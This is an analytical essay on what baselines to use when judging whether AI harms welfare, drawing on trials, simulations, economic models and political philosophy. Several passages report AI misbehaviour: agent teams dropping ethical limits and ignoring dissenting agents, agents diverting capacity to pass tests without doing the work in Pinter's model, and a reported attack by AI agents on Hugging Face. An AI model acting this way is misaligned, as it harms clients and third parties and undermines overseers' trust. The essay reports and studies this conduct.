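A fall in employment doesn't establish that people are worse off. Work takes time and effort as well as providing income, and society can gain when it takes fewer people to produce the same thing. Axios reports that output in the American white-collar industries kept growing while employment fell by 1.9% from its 2022 peak. The gains may reach most people if prices fall or wages rise, but they go mainly to shareholders if profits rise, and a count of jobs doesn't show which has happened.

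The number of missing jobs also doesn't show what happened to the people who would have had them. If 1.5 million people each take another job that pays $5,000 a year less, they lose $7.5 billion a year in total. If they all stay out of work instead and each loses $60,000 a year, they lose $90 billion, though the number of missing jobs is the same. American manufacturing had 3 million fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), yet total employment had grown by millions and unemployment averaged 4.6%. Many of the jobs in factory towns never came back, even though the national figures had recovered.

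In Revelio Labs' data on call-centre workers in middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other service, sales or office jobs, where they usually earn less than before. Many of them therefore lose income, but much less than their entire old salary.

Employment can also stay on trend while people's lives get worse. A worker who keeps her job but has less say over it, or fears losing it, isn't counted among the missing jobs. Employment data omit most effects of AI on patients, students and customers. A trend in life satisfaction or health would be closer to a measure of aggregate welfare, but it would need the same assumptions about what would have happened without AI deployment.

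### A baseline that wears out

A trend baseline becomes less reliable the longer AI is in use. With extrapolation, this is because small errors in the growth rate accumulate. In Levanon's data, the difference between projecting growth of 1.2% and 1.9% a year was about 1.5 million jobs after six years, and it would be about 3.3 million after twelve.

Comparison groups wear out because AI reaches them too. Construction workers have little exposure to chatbots, but AI companies employ many of them to build data centres. That raises employment in the less exposed group and widens the gap, even if no office worker has lost anything. As less exposed occupations find their own uses for AI, the comparison becomes one between heavy and light users. Neither group then represents life without AI. (AI developers face a similar problem when they judge each new model against the ones already on the market.)

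Researchers could avoid this problem by deciding at random who goes without AI, but METR (2026), an American research organisation that tests AI systems, found that such experiments had become difficult to run. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source software developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, economists had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. METR (2025) worried that people would overgeneralize the result and conclude that AI tools were not useful.

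METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI than without it (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These figures suggest an improvement, but METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped.

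The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks because they feared having to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people, although METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

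Holding back tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five, so the average saving is 35%. If she withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is about 24%. The experiment is still properly randomised, but it leaves out much of the work where AI makes the most difference.

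Lost skills can cause an error in the opposite direction. One developer told METR that working the old way felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Suppose a task took her ten hours before she had AI, takes eight hours with it, and would now take twelve without it because she is out of practice. A trial would find that AI saves a third of her time, but it saves only a fifth compared with before she had AI. Like the surveys about giving up chatbots, the trial's result would include the difficulty of breaking a habit.

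METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Better pay and stricter rules could bring reluctant developers back into the group without AI, but they would still have the habits they formed while using it.

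## Is it harmful compared with AI that is better designed or coordinated?

The better-AI baseline compares one version of AI with another that is better designed or better coordinated. Researchers can make this comparison even when nobody is left without AI.

Better design means the same people use AI for the same purposes, but developers have built the product differently. Better coordination means the systems stay the same, but the people who build, buy and use them, or the AI agents themselves, take more account of how their choices affect one another. In the first example of the collaboration game, better design would have helped people about seven times as much as better coordination. The distinction matters because different people would have to make each improvement, since a company can redesign its own chatbot but can't coordinate a whole industry.

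### One model, two tutors

The clearest evidence on design comes from a large high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly a thousand students.

About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The three groups differed only in what they could use during practice:

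- One group had textbooks and notes but no AI.
- Another could also use an unrestricted chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT.
- The last could use a guarded tutor, which ran on the same model. Teachers had given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints and keep the answer back.

The table shows average scores out of 100, worked out from the estimates in the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

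| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, students did 48% better with the unrestricted chatbot than without AI, and 127% better with the tutor. On the exam, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI, and students who had used the tutor did about the same as that group.

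The 17% fall comes from comparing the unrestricted chatbot with no AI, so it doesn't show that AI in general harms learning. The tutor was also AI, and comparing it with no AI shows no clear harm, though the margin of error runs from about 9% worse to 7% better, so a small effect either way is possible. Testing whether the chatbot's design harms learning requires comparing the two AI groups, which had the same model and the same problems. Students who used the unrestricted chatbot scored about 5 points, or 16%, lower than those who used the tutor.

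On the exam, the unrestricted chatbot looks harmful compared with both no AI and the tutor. During practice, it looks helpful compared with no AI, since students scored 13.7 points more with it, but harmful compared with the tutor, since they scored 22.4 points less.

Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the right answers and withheld them from students. To find out which difference mattered, Bastani and colleagues asked the unrestricted chatbot "What is the answer?", the message students had sent it most often. It was right only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were errors of logic, but students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where it made more of them. The researchers therefore think the main trouble was that students used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a more accurate model would not fix this, and students might rely on it even more.

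Students with the unrestricted chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, so a survey asking what it was worth to them would probably have missed the loss. Students with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The warning in the parents' experiment could also mislead parents, because it resembles the result for the unrestricted chatbot but would describe the tutor poorly.

Exam marks are also a very indirect measure of welfare, and students took this exam straight after practice. The better design took more work, because teachers had to prepare material for every problem. It avoided the harm but did no better than textbooks and notes.

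A later trial is more encouraging. *One Click Away* (2026) reports on 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where randomly chosen students used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor set to coach them rather than give answers. Their mathematics improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The gain is small, and some of it may come from Khan Academy's ordinary lessons and exercises.

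### Teams of agents

Coordination among AI agents is harder to study, partly because researchers rarely measure how people fare. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve tasks both to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model. In ten tasks, the agents were consultants to clients such as a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. The researchers modelled the clients' problems on cases where American federal agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

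Teams of agents using Anthropic's Opus 4.1 did better on business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles for its models less closely. Human raters scored the ethics of 74 consulting proposals from 0 to 1, based on what would happen if the client carried them out. The single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal could earn a perfect ethics score, but that accounts for only about 22% of the gap in the automated grader's scores.

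The agents' messages suggest two causes. Managers divided each job into narrow parts, and agents working on one part often left out ethical limits that applied to the whole job. When an agent did raise a concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

The baseline here is one agent doing the whole job, which needs no coordination. A team that passed the ethical limits on to every member would be a closer match to the better-coordination baseline. Shen and colleagues tried simple forms of review, but these did not close the ethics gap between teams and single agents. Changing the model worked better. With Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, though it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's models had a gap only in some scenarios. So better design can sometimes fix poor coordination, and the finding doesn't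 hold for AI teams in general.

None of these scores measures welfare. The sepsis task comes closest, because it records both the cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed. The teams found most of the cheapest policies, and those policies also missed the most cases. Whether people are worse off depends on how bad a missed case is. Suppose a team's policy saves $100 per patient but misses one more case per thousand patients. Welfare falls only if a missed case is worse than losing $100,000, which seems likely for an illness that often kills.

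### How a group gets stuck

The agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* have no job to do. The researchers put 50 agents in a group, told one agent at a time what all the others thought, and asked which of two positions it supported. They tried nine models and 100 pairs of positions. In almost every case, one formula gives a good fit for the probability that an agent picks the first position:

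P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first position minus the share supporting the second, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

When β = 2 and h = 0.2, agents lean mildly towards the first position. An agent picks that position 69% of the time if the group is evenly divided, but only 4% of the time if everybody else supports the second position. A group that begins on the second position will therefore tend to stay there, with about 94% of agents supporting it despite leaning towards the first. With β = 2, a group can get stuck like this if h is below about 0.27. If h is higher, the group moves to the first position.

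For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. Outsiders can also cause a group to get stuck. On one question, adding 35 agents that never changed their answer tipped a group of 50, and the group stayed that way after those agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

The baseline is the position that the same group reaches from an even split, not the position of an agent acting alone. The paper calls a group misaligned if it gets stuck on the opposite side. This definition is about opinions and has no fixed connection with welfare. If the agents leaned towards a harmful position, getting stuck on the other side would be an improvement. In one of the main examples, whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex, people disagree about which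 side is better. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the general point that a misaligned system may do no harm and an aligned one may do some.

### Agents that go shopping

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, do measure welfare, at least for customers. Their team, nearly all of it at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI assistants buy for customers and other agents sell for restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants certain items and certain extras, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. What she gains from a purchase is

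gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Value is twice the average price of what she wants. If her meal usually costs $10, she gains $12 from a suitable restaurant that charges $8, and $8 from a suitable one that charges $12. If she requires live music and her assistant pays $8 at a restaurant without it, she loses $8.

The main baseline is the optimum, where every customer buys from the cheapest suitable business. The researchers also calculated what customers would gain under three simpler rules:

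- picking at random among businesses that sell the right items
- picking the cheapest of those businesses, whatever extras it has
- picking at random among businesses with both the right items and the right extras

When each assistant received a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum and beat even the last rule. When assistants had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models beat only the first two rules. Whether the same shopping agents count as beneficial or harmful therefore depends on the baseline. None of the baselines is a person doing her own shopping, so the experiment can't show whether customers would be better off without AI.

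It does test the effect of better coordination fairly well, because the models stay the same while the market changes. Lengthening the list of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the assistants contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better product did. With these models, customers would have been better off in a market that showed fewer results.

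Customers' welfare is only part of total welfare, though. If an assistant pays $12 for a meal when it could have paid $8, the customer loses $4 but the restaurant gains it, so the total may not change. If the assistant buys a meal that doesn't meet the customer's needs, $20 of value is lost. The measured shortfall includes both kinds of loss, so it probably overstates the loss to society.

### Why a joint cut in AI capacity could help

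Investors can have a coordination problem even if each invests sensibly. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which firms buy AI capacity and hand it to AI agents. Each agent uses part of its capacity for useful work and diverts the rest to something its owner doesn't want, such as passing tests without doing the job properly. Owners expect this but can't stop it. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a common disaster is to destroy part of everybody's output. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, illustrates how diversion at one firm can harm others with the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

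An investor deciding whether to buy more capacity considers how her own agent will behave but treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed. When all investors buy more, both rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, and since the agents care partly about profit, they divert more. A higher risk of disaster has the same effect, because a disaster would wipe out profits but not affect the agents' test scores. The higher risk is also bad in itself. Each investor ignores these harms because her own purchase barely changes wages or the risk of disaster.

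In Pinter's numerical example, investors choose a capacity of 1. The last unit costs 0.200 and is worth 0.200 to the investor, but only 0.141 to society. Welfare is highest at a capacity of about 0.86, so everyone would gain if all investors cut back by 14% together. The gain is small. By a rough calculation from these figures, it is 0.004 in the model's units of welfare, equivalent to raising people's consumption by 0.4% in the first of the model's two periods.

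Pinter proves that a small joint cut in capacity raises welfare under certain conditions. The agents must be diverting some capacity, since investors would otherwise choose the right amount. The extra diversion that one unit of diversion causes by raising the risk, which Pinter calls Γ, must also be below 1. If Γ is 0.5, one unit leads to another 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2 units. If Γ is above 1, a small joint increase in capacity raises welfare instead.

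The proof also assumes that the economy has only one sector. Suppose instead that some firms make software, others make devices, and people need both. If device makers buy more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Useful work then pays better for the software firms' agents, and they divert less. In Pinter's two-sector example, this benefit is large enough that more capacity in one sector would raise welfare. A small charge on AI capacity helps in one sector and hurts in the other, so a regulator would need to know which sector was which.

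The model can't be used to judge whether AI is harmful compared with no AI, because its firms produce nothing without AI. It also doesn't measure how much capacity real agents divert. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers imply fairly little diversion for now. This evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that today's investment is far above the best level.

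### AI without the added warming

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses a larger model to compare AI with two baselines at once. It adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, and considers two scenarios. In one, AI raises growth modestly, as earlier computers did, and output per person grows by about 2.1% a year. In the other, AI is as transformative as an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100. Without AI, growth would slow to 1.8%.

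They then compare three worlds. The first has no AI. The second has AI's economic benefits and its help in adapting to climate change, but no added warming. The third has AI with all its emissions. The difference between the first two is the most that AI could add to welfare, and the difference between the second and third is the welfare lost to AI's emissions. The net effect is the gain minus the loss. The table gives all three as permanent percentage changes in consumption.

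| AI's effect on growth | Climate policy | Gain without added warming | Climate cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Weak | +7.62 | −1.59 | +6.03 |
| Transformative | Weak | +87.18 | −23.24 | +63.94 |
| Modest | Best carbon tax | +7.62 | −0.28 | +7.34 |
| Transformative | Best carbon tax | +87.18 | −0.99 | +86.19 |

In every row, AI is beneficial compared with no AI (the net effect) but harmful compared with the same AI without the added warming (the climate cost). With a much higher estimate of the damage from warming, however, modest AI under weak policy brings a gain of 14.74% and a cost of 15.60%, so it is harmful on both baselines.

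However, the weak-policy rows probably overstate the harm from AI. The gain is the same under every climate policy, which implies that the first two worlds always have the temperatures of a world with the best carbon tax. If so, the weak-policy rows compare a world with AI and weak policy to worlds with good policy, and their losses include harm from the weak policy itself. Without AI, weak policy raises the warming expected this century from 2.6°C to 3.4°C, and modest AI adds only another 0.1°C. Most of the 1.59% therefore seems to come from weak policy. The one negative result might too, since the same high damage estimate gives a net gain of 13.57% with the best carbon tax.

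Better-designed AI could prevent only part of the warming. In the modest case, by 2100 computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and faster growth across the whole economy adds 12.8 billion. Cleaner data centres would reduce only the emissions from computing. A carbon tax would reduce both, but governments would have to coordinate on it.

### Can't someone always imagine a better AI?

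If any imaginable improvement can serve as a baseline, every AI system counts as harmful, so calling one harmful is uninformative. The best way to avoid this problem is to ask for evidence of what the better version would achieve.

People have built and tested some of the better alternatives. The guarded tutor ran on the same model as the unrestricted chatbot, in the same school and term, so the 5-point difference in exam marks measures how far the chatbot fell short of a real alternative rather than an imagined perfect tutor. Researchers have also compared single agents with teams, and short lists of search results with long ones, but they used invented tasks and customers, so those results are a weaker guide to what would happen to people.

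It also matters when the alternative became available. Opus 4.5 came out after Opus 4.1, so its better behaviour in teams is a reason to switch now, but it doesn't show that people who used teams of Opus 4.1 earlier had passed up a better option.

Other alternatives exist only in calculations. The optimum in the simulated market requires somebody to know every price and every extra, Pinter's 14% cut depends on the chosen parameters, and nobody could build the world in which AI brings all its growth and no warming. Ye and colleagues estimate that for AI to add no emissions overall, its uses would have to cut the carbon intensity of the economy by about 28% in the modest case and 90% in the transformative one. Such baselines are still useful for finding where losses come from, but a judgment of harm based on them depends on the model being right. Pinter's second sector shows how easily a reasonable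 change to a model can reverse the advice. A carbon tax is a more realistic alternative, since countries such as Sweden have had one for decades, but its effect on AI's climate damage has only been modelled.

Even a tested alternative may do less good outside the test. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure students didn't open other websites. At home, a student whose AI tutor only gives hints can ask a different chatbot for the answer.

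## What counts as the best feasible alternative?

If one company makes its chatbot withhold answers, students may move to another company's chatbot. A government could make the other companies change their products too, and several governments together could deal with companies based abroad. The best feasible alternative therefore depends on whose options we are considering. It also depends on how soon they had to act, what they could have known, and what they would have had to give up to make the change.

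### Feasible for whom?

Suppose that 100 students do their homework with unrestricted chatbots, and that each would gain 10 units of welfare from a guarded tutor like the one in the Turkish trial. Preparing the tutor's material would cost the equivalent of 150 units. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

One developer has 40 of these students. If it replaces its chatbot with the tutor and 30 of them leave for another company, only 10 students benefit. They gain 100 units in total, which is less than the cost of the material.

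A government could require every company in the country to provide guarded tutors. Suppose 20 students would still find an unrestricted chatbot abroad, and enforcement would cost 250 units. If all governments adopted the rule together, perhaps only 5 students would find one, but negotiating the agreement would cost another 50 units.

| Who acts | Students who benefit | Gain | Cost | Change in welfare |
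|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10 | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| One government | 80 | 800 | 400 | +400 |
| All governments | 95 | 950 | 450 | +500 |

The developer's best option is to leave its chatbot unchanged, so the welfare effect of the present chatbots is zero compared with that option. The effect is −400 compared with the government's best option and −500 compared with the best that all governments could do together.

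A group can always let its members do what they would have done separately, so its best option is at least as good as that. But large groups find it harder to act. Nobody decides for all governments, so the figure of −500 is a poor guide to what any particular person should have done.

An actor's unwillingness to take an option doesn't make it infeasible. A company that can afford a better design but prefers the extra profit could still choose the better design. If unwillingness made an option infeasible, the actual arrangement would be the only feasible one, because everyone involved did what they were willing to do. But other people's unwillingness can limit what an actor can do. The developer in the example can't stop its rivals from offering unrestricted chatbots, but the government can.

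Which alternative is best also depends on the period counted. Suppose switching to a safer system makes people 150 units worse off at first, then brings them 40 units of benefit a year. After three years they are 30 units worse off for having switched, and after ten years they are 250 units better off. Someone who counts only the first three years will find that the old system was the best feasible one.

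It is harder to decide how much knowledge the baseline should assume. Suppose that before the Turkish trial, a developer thought a guarded tutor had a one in ten chance of helping each student by 10 units, and would otherwise annoy them and leave them 2 units worse off. The expected result is a loss of 0.8 units per student (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2), so keeping the old chatbot was reasonable, even if the tutor would have helped. A baseline chosen with hindsight measures how much the students missed, but one limited to what the developer knew is fairer for judging the developer, although the developer could perhaps have found out sooner by running its own trial.

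### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

Economists have long argued about whether to compare real arrangements with ideal ones, a practice the American economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana approach" in a 1969 article. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticizing the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in invention. Once somebody has made a discovery, it would be best to let everyone use it for free, but a company that gave its discoveries away could not pay for its research. Arrow concluded that markets fall short of the ideal and that governments should pay for more research.

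Demsetz replied that a gap between the market and the ideal doesn't show that the market is inefficient, because every real alternative may also fall short of the ideal. To recommend government research, an economist would have to compare the actual performance of markets and government agencies.

Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) recounts three errors that Harold Demsetz said are encouraged by the nirvana approach, which compares existing arrangements with an ideal: assuming the alternative must be better, treating it as free, and expecting people to behave differently under it. Someone who says AI would be better in public hands could make all three. She might not check how well public agencies run complicated software, she might forget delays and the expense of inspectors, and she might imagine officials who never put their own careers first.

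Demsetz may not have followed his own advice. Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz's well-known paper on the origins of private property, published two years before he gave that advice, is a perfect example of the nirvana approach. In Cole's view, Demsetz purports to compare institutions in that paper but analyses only one.

The advice also favours existing institutions. A new institution has no record to examine, so nobody can say how well an international AI inspectorate would work until governments set one up. If economists accept only comparisons between institutions with a record, nobody could justify trying a new kind of institution.

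### Williamson's criterion

The economist Oliver Williamson turned the same idea into a rule he called the remediableness criterion. Under this rule, economists should presume that a practice is efficient unless a better feasible alternative can be "described and implemented with expected net gain" (quoted in Fabella 2016). So a critic has to describe the alternative, show that somebody could introduce it, and show that the expected gain would exceed the cost of introducing it.

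In the collaboration game with mild model collapse, free use of AI passes Williamson's test, because the burden of enforcing the planner's cap would exceed the cap's benefit. Fabella calls a shortfall from the ideal a "proto-failure" and counts it as a market failure only if an imperfect government could improve matters.

Counting costs is right, but if political resistance counts as a cost, the criterion can excuse almost anything. The economist George Stigler argued in 1992 that America's sugar programme, which raises the price of sugar, should count as efficient because it had survived so long in a democracy. Williamson accepted that a practice's survival is some evidence in its favour, but allowed critics to rebut that presumption by showing that the politics behind the practice were unfair.

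This exception matters for AI. Suppose AI companies lobby so hard against a safety rule that no legislature can pass it. The rule is now infeasible for legislatures, so the companies' products look better compared with the remaining alternatives. It would be absurd to give the companies credit for this, since they could have stopped lobbying. When we judge a company, we shouldn't count its own resistance as an obstacle to the alternative.

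### The theory of the second best

Demsetz and Williamson were concerned with the cost of reaching a better arrangement. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster had raised a different problem in 1956, that removing one flaw from an imperfect arrangement can make it worse.

Suppose a company has a monopoly on an AI service that writes letters to public offices. Each letter costs the company $2 to produce, and at a price of p dollars people buy (10 − p) million letters a month. Officials also spend $4 worth of time on every letter, which neither the company nor its customers pay for. The company makes the most profit by charging $6 and selling 4 million letters. With competition, the price would fall to $2 and people would buy 8 million.

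If people send q million letters and each costs officials h dollars, welfare in millions of dollars a month is

W = (8 − h)q − q²/2

This is the value of the letters to the people who send them, minus the cost of producing them and the officials' time.

| | Each letter costs officials $4 | Letters cost officials nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 8 | 24 |
| Competition | 0 | 32 |

The ideal has competition and no burden on officials. But if nobody can reduce the burden, competition lowers welfare from 8 to 0, because the monopoly's high price was keeping the number of letters down.

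More generally, welfare depends on several choices, and at the ideal each has its best value given the others. If something forces one away from its ideal value, the best values of the others usually change too. In the formula, the best number of letters is q = 8 − h, so it is 8 million if letters cost officials nothing and 4 million if each letter costs them $4.

Choosing a better-AI baseline by removing the most obvious flaw is therefore risky. A critic who noticed only the monopoly would compare it with a competitive market and assume people would be better off there.

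Counting flaws is a bad way to measure closeness to the ideal, though it makes competition seem closer because competition has one flaw instead of two. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it plausible that the best achievable state is the one closest to the ideal if we describe states only by things that are valuable in themselves, and if more of each is always better. Low prices and large numbers of letters are not valuable in themselves. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem to moral and political principles, where it would mean that if a society can't fully satisfy one principle, fully satisfying the others may not be best.

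People can also use the theorem to defend any existing flaw by saying that removing it might make things worse. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* objects that the theory amounts to filling "imaginary economic boxes". The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when the full optimum is out of reach, fixing flaws one at a time is often still best. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disagrees, arguing that the effect of any single change depends on its context.

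The letters example supports Lipsey. Relieving officials of the burden of the letters raises welfare with or without competition, but whether competition helps depends on how large that burden is. If each letter cost officials $1 instead of $4, competition would raise welfare from 20 to 24. An unplanned set of flaws would be the best available combination only by luck. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure the burden, and it supports keeping the monopoly no more than ending it.

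### Does the global order harm the poor?

Philosophers have had a very similar dispute about world poverty. Thomas Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries, together with the rulers of most poor ones, harm the global poor by imposing a global order that leaves about 2.5 billion people in severe poverty. This order consists of the system of states and the rules of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge's baseline is a just order that somebody could feasibly have designed. For the sake of argument, he requires only that it fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He estimates that the poor would need an extra 1% of the world's product.

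Risse considers other baselines in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* and finds no harm. He argues that the poor are far better off than in the past. About 75% of people lived on less than a dollar a day in 1820, compared with just over 20% when he wrote. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years between 1950 and 1999.

Risse thinks we can't compare today's world with one where the global order never developed. Researchers can study what EU membership did for Poland by looking at similar countries outside the EU, but they have no second world to compare with ours. Nobody knows what people who were never born would have done over several centuries without European conquest. He also rejects a comparison with an imaginary state of nature where everyone has a fair share of resources, because it could show that something is wrong but not who is to blame.

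| Baseline | Does the global order harm the poor? |
|---|---|
| The world 50 or 200 years ago | No, it has helped them greatly (Risse) |
| A world without the global order | Nobody can know (Risse) |
| A fair state of nature | The comparison can't show who is to blame (Risse) |
| A feasible, more just order | Yes (Pogge) |

Pogge readily accepts that nobody can know what a world without the global order would be like, because then nobody can use that world to defend the present one. He answers the comparison with the past with a parallel to American slavery. If the share of people in slavery had been shrinking by 1845 and their treatment had been improving, those still enslaved would have had the same claim to be free.

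Risse had expected an objection like this about Black Americans, who were better off under segregation than under slavery. He replied that they belonged to a single society that gave them an inferior status, and that identifiable people were responsible. Pogge answers that the world is now a single society in this sense and that its political elites are responsible for its rules. On inferior status, he argues that slavery would still be wrong if anyone could fall into it by failing to repay a debt, even if conditions were improving.

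Pogge and Risse also read the poverty figures differently. According to the World Bank data that Pogge uses, the number of people living on less than $2 a day rose slightly from 2,497 million in 1987 to 2,505 million in 2004, while their share of the world's population fell from 50% to 39%. Risse thinks the share of people in poverty matters more than the number. Pogge argues that ending severe poverty gets easier as the world gets richer, so good averages make the remaining poverty harder to justify.

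Pogge seems right that past progress doesn't excuse avoidable poverty. But his baseline depends on the claim that minor changes to the global order would prevent most severe poverty. He proposes a Global Resources Dividend, under which countries would help the poor by paying a small part of the value of the natural resources they use or sell. Whether it would work is partly a factual question. Elsewhere, Risse discusses the view that economic progress depends mainly on the quality of institutions. If that view is right, money from abroad might achieve less than Pogge expects. Finnin, in *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis*, reports that Risse accepts that the global order does a limited kind of harm, because it could do more to help poor countries build institutions. Finnin sides with Pogge, arguing that global poverty is too urgent and severe for this to be enough.

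People can take the same positions on AI. A defender can point out that people live longer and earn more than before AI, and that nobody can observe a world where it never spread. A critic can reply that neither point addresses the complaint of someone harmed by a defect that developers could have fixed, and that richer companies can fix defects more easily. Like Pogge, the critic then has to show that the fix was available and would have worked.

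### Nozick's test and Cohen's objection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick allows people to take unowned things as private property if nobody ends up worse off than in a baseline where those things stayed free for everyone to use. A person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever she likes. But a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials may refuse to sell it, because the patients are no worse off than if she had never made it.

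G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares private ownership only with an unowned commons. Suppose Ann and Bo each get 10 units from land they both use freely. If Ann takes the land and hires Bo, the work is better organised, and she gets 20 while he gets 11. Nozick's test allows this because Bo gains 1 unit. But if Bo had taken the land and hired Ann, he could have had 20, and if they had owned it jointly, each might have had 15.5. Nozick gives no good reason to ignore these possibilities.

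Cohen's objection is convincing, but it doesn't provide a replacement for Nozick's test. If everyone had to do at least as well as under every other arrangement, no arrangement of the land would pass, because either Ann or Bo could always have had 20. Adding up welfare doesn't help choose between the three forms of ownership either, since the total is 31 under each. Ann and Bo disagree about how to divide the gain, and the division affects W only if the adding rule gives more weight to the worse off.

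Companies that train AI on public writing are in a similar position to Ann. The writers may be slightly better off than if nobody had trained a model on their work, but far worse off than if they had owned a share of the models. Shared ownership may not have been feasible, though, because working out what each of several million writers should get might cost more than most of them would receive.

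### Could AI have taken another direction?

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu thinks a much better kind of AI was available. In *Harms of AI* (2021), he describes how AI could damage privacy and competition, automate too much work while doing little for productivity, and distort political debate. He argues that these harms come from how companies develop and use AI and are not inherent in the technology. MIT Sloan quotes him from the same period as saying, "Our current trajectory automates work to an excessive degree". In testimony to the US Senate, Acemoglu (2023) called the alternative a "pro-human" direction, meaning one good for workers and citizens.

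*Harms of AI* mostly explains how the harms could arise. Even if they have all occurred, it would take other evidence to show that developers could have avoided them by taking another direction.

The most direct evidence would be two tools for the same job, one that helps workers do it and one that does it in their place, with similar costs and technology from the same period. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues offers partial evidence, since it covers both occupations where AI mostly automates tasks and occupations where it mostly assists people. But these are different occupations, and perhaps nobody could have built a good assistant for the jobs that were automated.

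Company records could also help. If developers dropped promising tools for workers because automation was more profitable, the other direction was available, but if they did so because the tools didn't work, it probably wasn't. Comparing countries could provide more evidence. American taxes fall more heavily on wages than on equipment and software, which gives companies a reason to automate even when a machine is no better than a worker. If developers who face different taxes build different tools from the same technology, governments can influence the direction of AI.

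Acemoglu often cites renewable energy as a precedent, because subsidies, regulation and public pressure led companies to develop much cheaper clean power. This is good evidence that governments can redirect a technology, but AI that is good for workers is harder to define than clean electricity. A tool that lets one copywriter do the work of two helps her but may put another out of a job.

### How product law handles the question

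Courts decide what was feasible when someone claims that a badly designed product injured them. Many American states use a test that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person has to show that the company could have adopted the alternative when it sold the product, but doesn't have to build it. Courts also consider the alternative's cost, any new dangers it would have brought, and whether it would have made the product less useful.

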